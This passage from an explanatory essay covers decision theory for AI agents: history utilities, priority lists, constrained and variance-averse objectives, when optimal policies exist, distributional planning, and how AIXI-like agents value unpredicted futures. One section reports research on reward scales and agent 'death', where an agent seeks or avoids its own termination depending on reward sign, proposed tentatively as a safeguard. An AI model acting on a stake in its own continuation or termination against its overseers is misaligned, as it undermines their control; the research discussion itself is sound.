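In terms of utility, this means

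u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t before any two possible futures multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1 and the agent faces equal chances of A and B, it is indifferent between putting t before A and putting t before B.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a history utility with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

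for every event t and history h, where r(t) is the reward for t and the empty history has a utility of 0. The formula follows from the axiom if we let B be the empty history and define r(t) as u(t). For example, rewards of 2, 3 and 4 with a discount factor of ½ throughout add up to 2 + ½(3 + ½ × 4) = 4.5. The empty history fixes the zero point, so only the unit of reward is arbitrary.

The preferences also determine the discount factors. If an event has a utility of 2 when it happens once and 3 when it happens twice in a row, its factor is ½, because the second occurrence adds half as much as the first. A factor of 1 for every event gives a plain sum of rewards, and a factor of 0 means nothing after the event matters.

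The fifth axiom rules out some ordinary goals. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and wants to press one button of each colour. This goal satisfies the four original axioms, because it can be expressed by giving a history utility 1 for success and 0 for failure. But the agent prefers blue in the second room if it pressed red in the first, and red if it pressed blue, so its first press determines which of the same two futures it prefers. The fifth axiom doesn't allow this, because it lets the first press only multiply the difference in utility between the two futures by a number from 0 to 1, which can't reverse a preference. The usual fix is to include the colour of the first button in the agent's description of the second room.

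### Rewards in order of priority

Shakerinava and colleagues extended these results to agents without continuity. They replace the fifth axiom with "memorylessness", which requires that putting an event in front of all possible futures either leaves their ranking unchanged or makes the agent indifferent between them. Together with completeness, transitivity and independence, this yields a priority list of utilities in which each event has a reward for every priority. With two priorities, the utilities of an event e followed by a history h are

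u₁(e·h) = r₁ + a·u₁(h),

u₂(e·h) = r₂ + b·u₁(h) + c·u₂(h).

The numbers r₁, r₂, a, b and c depend on the event. If the event makes the future irrelevant, a, b and c are all 0. Otherwise, a and c are positive. The first priority may affect the second line, but the second priority never affects the first line, because otherwise a gain in the lower priority could outweigh a loss in the higher one. If the preferences satisfy the fifth axiom with the same γ for every event, then a = c = γ and b = 0.

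The endless series of prizes described earlier is also a counterexample to the theorem's claim of a finite list. In this case, each further prize is one more repetition of the same event. Adding a repetition in front moves every prize up one place and leaves the ranking unchanged, so memorylessness holds. The problem does not arise if there are finitely many kinds of event and one discount factor for all of them, because the utility of every history is then a weighted sum of the same finite set of rewards.

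The formulas become easier to interpret when the first priority is to avoid a disaster, which again has the utilities −1 and 0. For any event that is not a disaster and does not end the history,

u₁(e·h) = u₁(h),

u₂(e·h) = [1 + u₁(h)]r(e) + γ(e)u₂(h).

For a lottery over futures, 1 + u₁ is the probability of avoiding disaster. A reward of 10 followed by a 20% risk of disaster gives the utilities −0.2 and 8. Rewards earned before a disaster don't count, because all histories with a disaster are equally bad.

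These agents can often plan as easily as ordinary ones. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the process has finitely many states and actions, a single reward and a discount factor below 1, one deterministic stationary policy (a fixed table with one action for each state) is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for priority lists, provided each priority's discount factor, a or c in the formulas above, is below 1 for every event.

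Their proof also describes a method in which the agent keeps, in each state, only the actions that are best for the first priority. Its prospects for the first priority are the same whichever of these actions it takes from then on, so choosing among them for the second priority is an ordinary problem with a single reward. The agent repeats this for each further priority.

The condition on discounting matters when the interaction can go on forever. Suppose an agent's first priority is to press a button at some point, and its second is to collect a small reward for each step before pressing it. Pressing one step later is always better, but never pressing is worst of all, so no policy is best.

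The safety model above also has a discount factor of 1 for its first priority, so the theorem does not cover it. The conclusion still holds for this model if the discount factors for ordinary rewards are below 1. The agent does not eventually have to act to avoid disaster, as it does to press a button. If it never takes an action that raises its lowest achievable risk, its actual risk stays at that level, however long it waits.

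### Limits on an average

Many designers use limits instead of priorities. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its average reward subject to a limit on the average of some other quantity. Suppose the limit is an average safety score of at least zero, and any option that meets it beats any option that does not. We can write each option as a pair (reward, safety).

This goal violates independence. The agent prefers (1, 0) to (10, −1) because only the first meets the limit. Mixing each half and half with (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 0). Both mixtures meet the limit, so the agent prefers the second, which has the higher reward.

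The goal also violates continuity. The agent prefers (2, 0) to (1, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, −1). But mixing (2, 0) with any chance of (0, −1), however small, brings the average safety below zero, so the mixture is worse than (1, 0). Bowling and colleagues also argue that constrained goals violate both axioms, but their example treats the same history as meeting the limit in one half of the argument and breaking it in the other.

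With a goal like this, the agent may need to act at random. Suppose it has one choice, between a fast route worth (10, −1) and a slow route worth (0, 1). The fast route breaks the limit and the slow one earns nothing, but a coin flip between them is worth (5, 0), which the agent prefers to both. Replacing the limit with a penalty does not reproduce this preference. If each point of safety counts as 5 points of reward, both routes have a value of 5 and the agent is indifferent between them and the coin flip. At any other rate, it strictly prefers one of the routes. A limit on an average may also guarantee little, since an agent that flips the coin still takes the unsafe route half the time.

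The best policy can depend on where the agent started. Suppose two roads lead to the same fork between the fast and the slow route, and the agent earns 1 point of safety on the northern road and none on the southern road. If the agent takes the fast route with probability q, the fork adds an average of 1 − 2q points of safety.

| Starting point | Average safety | Highest permitted q |
|---|---|---|
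| North | 2 − 2q | 1 |
| South | 1 − 2q | ½ |
| Either, with equal chances, and the same q from both | 1.5 − 2q | ¾ |

An agent that looks only at the fork cannot tell which q is right. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, priorities and limits differ because priorities violate only continuity, while limits on an average also violate independence. The example supports this explanation, at least for the need to randomise, because under independence a mixture is never better than both of its parts.

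### Average return minus variance

An agent's return is the sum of its rewards, discounted if necessary. Someone who dislikes unpredictable returns might rank policies by the average return minus k times its variance. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent of this kind that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If both first rewards are equally likely, its four deterministic plans compare as follows:

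| Plan | Possible returns | Average | Variance | Value if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always add 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always add 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Add the same as the first reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Add the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the opposite beats always adding 1 when 1 > 1.5 − k/4, that is, when k > 2. Randomising between plans does not help, because the variance of a mixture is never lower than the average variance of its parts. So when k > 2, the agent needs to remember its first reward. If it sees the same state whichever first reward it got, no policy that depends only on the present state can follow the best plan.

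Bowling and colleagues blame the fifth axiom and suggest adding more information about the past to the state. This would be enough for an agent that simply wants a return of exactly 1, because ordinary step-by-step rewards can express its goal once the state includes the first reward. Such an agent has a history utility and the same best plan, and violates only the fifth axiom.

The agent that dislikes variance violates independence too. Let k be 5. The agent prefers a certain return of 1.1 to a certain return of 1, since a certain return has no variance and its value is just the return. Now mix each half and half with a return of 0. The first mixture has an average of 0.55 and a variance of 0.3025, for a value of −0.9625. The second has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a value of −0.75, so the agent now prefers the second. This preference also violates dominance, because the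 first mixture gives the same chance of a larger return.

Memory alone therefore does not solve this agent's problem. Suppose k is still 5, the first reward was 1, and the agent remembers it. The agent can now choose a return of 1 or 2, and neither option has any variance, so a forward-looking agent adds 1 and breaks its plan. To add 0 as planned, the agent must still care about the branch in which the first reward would have been 0.

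### When is some policy best at every point?

In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) looked for the weakest assumptions under which a best policy exists. One motive was that developers train language models on people's comparisons between outputs, while most of the theory assumes that these comparisons reflect some reward function. They considered interactions with a fixed number of steps and finitely many observations and actions. The environment may respond to the entire history, and a policy counts as best only if, after every history that can arise, no other policy does better from then on.

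They prove that a deterministic best policy exists if the preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy the one-way version of independence, under which A ≽ B implies that A's mixture with any C is at least as good as B's. The proof works backwards:

1. At the last step, the agent picks a best action after each history.
2. One step earlier, every action leads to a mixture of the situations it has already dealt with. By one-way independence, improving any part of a mixture never makes the whole worse. So the agent can keep its later choices fixed and pick the action that is best given those choices.
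3. Choosing at random between actions is a mixture of options that are no better than the best action, so it is no better either.

This argument doesn't use continuity, so agents with priority lists have best policies. It also applies to agents that no history utility can represent because they violate the other direction of independence. One example is Stuart Armstrong's agent, who wants only some chance of a title.

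Colaço Carr and colleagues describe another agent, which ranks options with no chance of disaster by expected utility, considers every other option worse, and ranks the risky options only by their chance of disaster. If two safe options of different value are each mixed with the same chance of disaster, the agent is indifferent between the mixtures, which violates two-way independence. The agent also violates continuity, but it still has a deterministic best policy.

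A complete and transitive ranking does not guarantee that some policy is best at every point. In a simplified version of their counterexample, an agent may press a button at each of two steps, and a coin is flipped after the first. If the agent is certain that the history begins with "no press, heads", it wants to press as often as possible. Otherwise, it wants to press as seldom as possible. At the start, no policy can guarantee heads, so the best plan is never to press. But if the agent does not press and the coin lands heads, it is then certain of that beginning and wants to press at the second step, so no policy is best at both points.

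This agent has a best plan at the start, but no policy that remains best as events unfold. The same is true of the agent that dislikes variance and of rank-dependent agents who make the Allais choices. With finitely many steps, observations and actions, any agent whose value changes continuously with the probabilities has a best plan at the start, even if independence fails. If continuity fails too, there may be no best plan even at the start. For example, an agent might want to open the left door with as high a probability as possible, but regard certainty as worthless. It then prefers 99.9% to 99%, 99.99% to 99.9%, and so on, so no plan is best.

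One can also change what "best" means. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) score each pair of outcomes by how strongly the agent prefers one to the other. These preferences may be circular. For example, someone who prefers whichever robot is better on two of three measures (position, speed and stability) can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A policy is best if no other policy beats it on average.

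Rock, paper, scissors shows why such a policy may have to randomise. Every fixed choice loses to another, but choosing each with a probability of one third ties on average with every strategy. The game violates both transitivity and independence. Rock beats scissors, but an even mixture of rock and paper loses to an even mixture of scissors and paper, with an average score of −¼ if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The 2026 paper proves that, for long-run averages, some stationary policy is unbeaten by any policy, including policies that remember the full history. The proof assumes that every deterministic stationary policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states, wherever it starts.

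### Planning with whole distributions

Ordinary planning methods store only the average return the agent can expect from each state, which is too little information when the agent's preferences depend on the shape of the return distribution. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, store the entire distribution of future returns and add a running total of past rewards, called the "stock", to the state. At each step, the agent picks the action that leads to the best distribution of the final total.

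The agent that wants a return of exactly 1 starts with a stock of −1 and adds each reward to it. If the first reward is 1, the stock becomes 0 and the agent then adds 0. If the first reward is 0, the stock stays at −1 and the agent then adds 1. An agent can aim for a different return by starting with a different stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this to train a single agent that can reach a range of specified scores in the video game Pong.

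The method finds a best policy in any interaction with a limited number of steps if the rule for ranking distributions meets two conditions:

- Indifference to mixtures: if one set of distributions is at least as good as another in every state, it remains so when chance decides which state the agent starts in. This plays the role of one-way independence.
- Indifference to discounting: multiplying all returns by the discount factor never reverses a preference.

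Without either condition, there is some decision problem in which the method picks a worse policy even if it starts from a best distribution. If the interaction can go on forever, the proof requires discounting, and small changes in the returns must change the value only slightly.

Every rule that averages a utility of the total return meets the first condition, and it trivially meets the second when there is no discounting. Earlier research showed that without a running total, methods of this kind can optimise only exponential utilities. Keeping a running total therefore greatly widens the range of expected utilities that step-by-step planning can optimise. It does not help the agent that dislikes variance, because that agent's preferences violate the first condition. With k = 5, the method makes this agent always add 1, which gives a value of 0.25 instead of 1.

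An agent can still optimize some rules that violate independence. One example is conditional value-at-risk, a common measure of risk that averages only the worst part of the distribution, here the worst half. By this measure, a certain 1 is better than an even chance of 0 or 10, whose worst half is 0. If we mix each option half and half with a certain 20, the worst halves average 1 and 5, so the preference reverses. The measure is a form of rank-dependent utility that gives the better half no weight.

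Ávila Pires and colleagues optimise this measure by choosing the right initial stock, an idea they take from the mathematicians Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott. The average of the worst half equals the highest value that

c + 2 × the average of min(return − c, 0)

can reach for any number c. For a fixed c, this is an ordinary expected utility. The agent can therefore choose c at the start, along with the plan that goes with it, and then carry out the plan step by step with a stock that starts at −c.

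The same device works for the agent that dislikes variance, because the variance is the smallest possible average squared distance from a fixed number c. The average return minus k times the variance is thus the highest average of

return − k(return − c)²

that any c achieves. In the worked example, the best c is 1. If the first reward is 1 and k is 5, a return of 1 is worth 1 and a return of 2 is worth 2 − 5 = −3, so the agent adds 0 as planned.

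The method works only if c stays fixed. If the agent chose c again after a first reward of 1, it would choose 2 and add 1. The method makes the agent a resolute chooser by giving it a history utility at the start, which it follows to the end. The plan still conflicts with what the agent would prefer if it considered only the future.

### How much an agent has to remember

Keeping the entire history is rarely practical, but an agent that cares only about the total reward can forget the order in which rewards arrived. After ten rewards of 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible totals.

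Colaço Carr and colleagues show when an agent with limited memory can follow a best policy, assuming that its preferences satisfy one-way independence. It can do so if and only if, at each step, every set of histories that it cannot tell apart has at least one action that is best after all of them. The agent that wants a return of exactly 1 fails this condition if it forgets its first reward, because adding 1 is best only if that reward was 0.

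Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to derive the necessary memory from the preferences. He considers people whose tastes or attitudes to risk depend on their past, such as consumers who grow used to a high standard of living. Two histories belong in the same group if they end in the same physical state, if the person evaluates every future plan the same way after both, and if they still belong together after any identical next step. The last condition lets the person update the group at each step without looking back at the full history.

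Under his assumptions, no coarser grouping supports step-by-step evaluation of these preferences. If the group also determines which choices are available, and the available choices vary continuously, the best policy that depends only on the group is as good as any policy that uses the full history. For some people the group amounts to a single number, such as a level of habit, but for others it may be as detailed as the history itself.

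Haskell assumes continuity and dynamic consistency but not independence. This is possible because a person evaluates a plan one step at a time, instead of only by its final probabilities. At each step, they summarise the possible futures in a single value, which need not be an average, and use that value to evaluate the previous step.

In this way, the rank-dependent agent with g(p) = p² can avoid its earlier conflict over whether to take $1 million or the gamble R. When it reaches the choice, R has a value of about 1.65 and the million has a value of 1. At the start, a plan to take R therefore gives a value of at least 1, plus an 11% chance of a further 0.65. The plan is worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008, which is more than the sure million. So the agent plans to take R, and takes it if it reaches the choice.

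In return, the agent has to care about the stages of a gamble. It values R's plan at 1.008 when the gamble comes in two stages, but at 0.9901 when a single draw gives the same final probabilities. It would therefore prefer the two-stage gamble to a sure million, and a sure million to the single draw. This conflicts with the assumption that only final probabilities matter, on which both the usual framework and Hammond's argument for independence rely. Caring about stages is less strange as a description of people, since splitting the Allais gambles into stages also made the Allais pattern much rarer in John Conlisk's experiment.

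## Infinite histories and incomplete predictions

An agent with a history utility always has a best policy if there are finitely many steps, observations and actions. If the interaction never ends, the agent can satisfy all four axioms and still have no best policy. An agent that learns about an unknown environment may also have hypotheses that predict only the start of a history, so it has to decide how much an unpredicted future is worth.

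### A button that is always worth more later

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent that can press a button at any step and doesn't discount later rewards. The first press earns a reward of 1 − 1/t at step t, and nothing else earns a reward. Pressing first at step 2 is therefore worth 0.5, pressing first at step 10 is worth 0.9, and never pressing is worth 0.

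This agent ranks lotteries over histories by expected utility, and every utility lies between 0 and 1, so its preferences satisfy the four axioms. For example, it prefers pressing at step 10 (utility 0.9) to pressing at step 2 (utility 0.5), and pressing at step 2 to never pressing (utility 0). As the continuity axiom requires, some mixture of pressing at step 10 and never pressing is exactly as good as pressing at step 2. A 5/9 chance of pressing at step 10 and a 4/9 chance of never pressing has an expected utility of 0.5.

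But no policy is best. Every history is worth less than 1, so every policy, even a randomised one, has an expected utility v below 1. Pressing at any step later than 1/(1 − v) is better. An agent that always waits for a better step never presses and gets 0.

The history utility here violates a different condition, also called continuity, which concerns utilities of histories rather than mixtures of lotteries. A history utility is continuous if events far enough in the future change it arbitrarily little. More exactly, for any history and any margin, there is a step n such that all histories that share its first n steps have utilities within that margin of each other. This fails for the history in which the agent never presses, because after a million steps without a press, the utility may still turn out to be either 0 or almost 1.

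An agent can also satisfy the second condition and violate the continuity axiom. Suppose it has two kinds of discounted reward and gives the first strict priority over the second. Each utility on its list is continuous over histories, but its preferences over lotteries violate the axiom.

### Why continuity over histories guarantees a best policy

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that a best policy exists for agents with suitably discounted rewards. The same argument works for any continuous history utility if there are finitely many actions and observations:

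1. Take a sequence of deterministic policies whose values approach the highest level that any policy can reach or approach.
2. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many policies in the sequence share one. Infinitely many of those also agree on what to do after each possible first observation, and so on for every later step. The shared choices define a limit policy.
3. Policies that agree for the first n steps give the same probabilities to everything that happens in those steps. Their values can differ only by as much as later events can change the utility. By continuity, this difference shrinks to zero as n grows, so the limit policy reaches the level that the sequence approaches.

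In the button example, the policies "press at step 2", "press at step 3" and so on also have a limit, "never press". Their values approach 1, but never pressing is worth 0.

Discounting removes the problem if the discount weights have a finite sum and the rewards are bounded, because the total of all sufficiently late rewards is then negligible. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, pressing at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ(1 − 1/t), which is highest at step 4, at about 0.49.

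Other ways of discounting can lead to endless delay. Lattimore and Hutter give a similar example in which the agent cares only about the present step and the next one. At every step, it plans to collect its reward at the next step, because the reward will be larger then, so it never collects anything. Unlike the agent with the undiscounted button, which has no best plan, this agent has a best plan at every step but never carries it out.

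Continuity over histories is sufficient for a best policy to exist, but it isn't necessary. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. This utility is also discontinuous at the history in which the agent never presses it, but pressing the button immediately is a best policy.

The direction of the jump also matters. Suppose the utility is 1 if a disaster never happens and 0 if it does. However long the agent has been safe, a disaster can still lower the utility from 1 to 0, so continuity fails. But if the disaster comes later and later in a sequence of histories, the limit is a history without a disaster, which is better than all of them. The limit policy is therefore at least as good as the proof requires, so the safety-first agent in the previous section can have a best policy without discounting its risk of disaster.

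If utilities are bounded, an agent with no best policy can still choose one whose value is as close as it likes to the supremum. Pressing at step 1,000 is worth 0.999, and an agent satisfied with that has no reason to wait longer.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of general intelligence. It considers every environment that a computer program can simulate, and gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them. It then follows the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to study what an ideal learner would do.

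Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. The argument above shows that the resulting agent has a best policy. But the agent also needs an expected utility for each policy, and AIXI's probabilities do not always add up to 1.

A program may produce observations for a while and then compute forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all the programs that do this, so AIXI cannot leave them out. Suppose it has narrowed its hypotheses down to two programs. One, with a weight of 0.9, gives equal chances to a light being on or off at the next step. The other, with a weight of 0.1, produces no further observations. AIXI then gives each state of the light a probability of 0.45, for a total of 0.9 rather than 1. An assignment of probabilities whose total can fall short of 1 in this way is called a semimeasure.

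One could divide both numbers by 0.9 to get 0.5 each, as the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed. This in effect ignores the program that stopped. Wyeth and Hutter think the lost probability could be used better, but see no standard way to redistribute it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes another method, which assigns the missing probability to an extra symbol that is not one of the possible observations. This brings the total back to 1, but the agent still needs a utility for histories that end in the extra symbol.

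### The missing probability as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. A history that stops is then worth the rewards collected up to that point. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death led to a state with a reward of 0 forever.

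The zero point of the reward scale therefore matters. No outcome is worse than death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and none is better if they lie between −1 and 0. An agent that knows it can expect only negative rewards will choose certain death when it can. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes no difference if the interaction is certain to go on forever, because it lowers the value of every policy equally. If histories can stop, the same change lowers the value of long histories more than that of short ones, so it changes the utility function in a way that is not arbitrary under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

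Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safeguard, since an agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself once it could. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous.

The death reading also has odd consequences for learning. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one with a 50% risk of death at every step and one with no risk. After surviving ten steps, it considers the safe hypothesis 1,024 times as likely as the other. It can never observe its own death, which would be the strongest evidence for the risky hypothesis. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk along the path it takes tends to zero, even if the true risk stays high. But it may keep believing that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

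The main objection to this reading is that the end of a program's output need not have anything to do with death. One program could stop at a point where nothing happens to the agent, while another could simulate the agent's destruction and keep producing blank observations afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Wyeth repeats in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of their paper, that nobody has sufficiently justified the death reading.

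### The missing probability as ignorance

On the alternative reading, the history continues, but the agent has no idea how. The agent's beliefs then fit many probability distributions over infinite histories, because the missing 0.1 could belong to any continuation or be divided among several. Philosophers call this collection a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee whose members each have their own probabilities and together represent one person's beliefs.

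The agent still has to compare policies, and Wyeth and Hutter consider a cautious rule for doing so, the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a utility that is never negative, it is

V = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upwards,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the agent's hypotheses guarantee to histories with a utility of at least b. A program that has stopped counts towards this probability only if every possible continuation reaches b. Like rank-dependent utility, the formula adds up weighted gains in utility.

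For bounded utilities, V equals the lowest expected utility across the distributions in the credal set. The agent therefore assigns the missing probability to the worst continuation at the point where each prediction stops. If the continuations have utilities from 0.2 to 0.8, a missing probability of 0.1 contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how much the choice of reading can matter. At each step, the agent takes action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2. Action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by ½ at step 1, ¼ at step 2, ⅛ at step 3, and so on.

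An agent that always takes action 1 gets ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 under either reading, because no probability is missing.

Now suppose it always takes action 2. The prediction has a probability of (½)ᵗ of reaching step t. Under the death reading, the agent gets 2 if this happens and nothing otherwise, and the reward has a weight of (½)ᵗ. The policy is therefore worth

2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

which makes action 1 the better choice.

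Under the Choquet rule, the agent assumes that the history continues in the worst possible way. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so at step t the agent counts on 2 with probability (½)ᵗ and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + (½)ᵗ. With the weights, the total is

(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) + (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3.

The ranking is now reversed, so always taking action 2 is better. Wyeth and Hutter remark only that the Choquet value exceeds 2/3. The worst-case rule ranks the risky action higher because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, whereas death gives none.

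Small changes to the rewards affect the two readings in different ways:

| Rewards | Always 1, either reading | Always 2, death | Always 2, Choquet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 and 2, but 0 is also possible | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| −1 and 0, after subtracting 2 from each | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |

The two readings agree in the second row. Wyeth and Hutter prove that they always agree if 0 is the lowest possible reward, because the worst continuation then adds nothing to what the agent has already earned. AIXI's usual value function can therefore be read either way.

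The third row shows an advantage of the Choquet rule. Subtracting 2 from every reward lowers all its values by 2 and doesn't change the ranking, whereas the risky action now ranks higher under the death reading. But the second row shows a weakness. Counting a reward of 0 as possible reverses the Choquet ranking, even if neither action ever produces that reward. Someone who uses the rule has to decide which continuations are possible at all, and can't base that decision on the agent's hypotheses.

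It is also unclear why an agent that does not know how a history continues should assume the worst. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. One could argue that an agent can steer only towards good results that it can predict, so what it cannot predict will usually turn out worse, but this hardly justifies expecting the worst possible outcome.

### How caution can violate independence

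The Choquet rule can violate independence when an agent evaluates bets on an infinite sequence of events it cannot fully predict. Suppose the sequence consists of red and black balls, and the predictions of the agent's only hypothesis stop before the first ball. A bet on red pays a utility of 1 if the first ball is red and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, the ball is black, so the bet is worth 0. A bet on black is worth 0 for the same reason.

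If a fair coin toss determines which of the two bets the agent gets, the agent has a 50% chance of holding the winning bet, whatever the colour of the ball. If it evaluates this mixture colour by colour, the worst case is ½, so it prefers the mixture to both bets. This preference violates independence.

Principi, Wakker and Wang (2023), in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, attribute such violations to hedging. The bet on black pays exactly when the bet on red does not, so mixing them removes the agent's exposure to the unknown colour. Mixing the bet on red with another bet on red would not reduce that exposure.

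In 1989, the economist David Schmeidler weakened independence to allow for this. His axiom applies only to mixtures of comonotonic options. Two options are comonotonic if there are no two states where one option does better in the first state than in the second while the other does better in the second than in the first, so they cannot hedge each other. With the usual continuity and monotonicity conditions, the axiom yields a utility function and a Choquet integral, as *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) recounts. The integral assigns weights to events. These weights need not add up as probabilities do, but the preferences determine them uniquely.

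Principi and colleagues tried the opposite restriction, requiring independence only for options that move in opposite directions, like the two bets. They first guessed that this would again give Schmeidler's theory, but proved that the restricted axiom, with the usual background conditions, already implies ordinary expected utility. So defenders and critics of independence in this setting can concentrate on cases where hedging is strongest.

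### Finite histories as outcomes

The Choquet rule becomes ordinary expected utility if histories that stop count as outcomes. Wyeth and Hutter prove this by moving each piece of missing probability to the finite history at which the prediction stops. The probabilities of all finite and infinite histories then add up to 1. Each finite history x gets the utility

u(x) = the lowest utility that any infinite continuation of x can have or approach,

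and the ordinary average over finite and infinite histories equals the Choquet integral. In the perilous environment, stopping before the first reward has a utility of 1, and stopping after one reward of 2 has a utility of 1 + ½ = 1.5. Averaging these utilities over all the points where the prediction may stop gives 4/3 again.

With u fixed in this way, the rule is linear in probabilities, so the agent satisfies independence over lotteries of finite and infinite histories. The coin also no longer gives an advantage in the ball example. Suppose the history records the coin and the bet before the prediction stops. Half the probability then goes to "heads, bet on red, stop" and half to "tails, bet on black, stop". The worst continuation is a black ball for the first history and a red ball for the second, so both have utility 0, and so does the mixture.

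The two evaluations differ because the first keeps the colour the same however the coin lands, while the second lets the worst colour depend on the coin. If "stop before the first ball" were the whole outcome, its utility would have to be 0 for each bet and ½ for the mixture. But an ordinary utility function gives an outcome the same utility in every lottery that contains it.

#### Utilities that resist the translation

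Every Choquet rule of this kind corresponds to a utility function over finite and infinite histories. But such a utility function corresponds to a Choquet rule only if it gives every finite history the same utility as its worst continuation.

The death reading often violates this condition. In the perilous environment, dying at the start has a utility of 0, which is lower than the worst continuation's utility of 1. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards fixes this, as in the second row of the table.

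This repair fails when some rewards are negative. An agent that dies keeps its total so far, whereas in the worst continuation it would go on losing reward. Death is then better than the worst continuation, and adding more possible continuations cannot improve the worst one. So the Choquet rule cannot represent an agent that considers some futures worse than death.

The difference also affects whether a program can approximate an agent's values. Suppose a program searches for AIXI's predictions by running more and more hypotheses for longer. The Choquet rule assigns any probability the program has not yet found to the worst continuation. When the program finds another prediction, that probability moves to something at least as good, so the estimated value never falls. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can approximate the value from below in this way if it can approximate the utility function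 from below.

Under the death reading with negative rewards, a new prediction may instead move probability from death to a worse outcome, which lowers the estimate. The approximation from below then fails in general. Avoiding this failure is a mathematical advantage of the Choquet rule, but it has no bearing on whether the rule's pessimism is reasonable.

### Utilities without a limit

All of this assumes that the averages exist. If utility has no upper limit, a lottery over infinitely many histories can have an infinite expected utility. Suppose a lottery L gives a utility of 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite.

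An agent that ranks such a lottery, L, above everything with a finite value violates both axioms. Suppose it prefers B to C, and both have finite values. Any mixture that gives L a positive probability has an infinite value, so no mixture of L and C is exactly as good as B, which violates continuity. An even mixture of B and L and an even mixture of C and L both have infinite value, so the agent is indifferent between them, which violates independence.

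Agents like AIXI can face infinite values even outside contrived lotteries. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, where the probabilities do not shrink too fast from one hypothesis to the next. A computable utility function then has a well-defined expected value only if it is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends this to repeated interaction, with a utility that depends on the agent's whole sequence of observations. If, for any level of utility, one can compute observations that guarantee at least that much, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.

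The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Suppose all programs are numbered, and program n has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ. As n increases, the largest number that any of the first n programs can produce before halting grows faster than any computable function. One can turn these programs into environments where the agent's observations have utility matching the number produced, whatever the agent does. For infinitely many of these environments, probability times utility is at least 1, so the expected utility sum does not converge. This happens for every policy, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies.

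De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest remedy. If there are finitely many actions and observations, continuity over histories already makes the utility bounded, because nothing after some step n changes it by more than 1 and the first n steps can go only finitely many ways. An agent could instead consider fewer environments, or care about something other than its own observations, in which case the theorem does not apply but the averages may still fail to exist.
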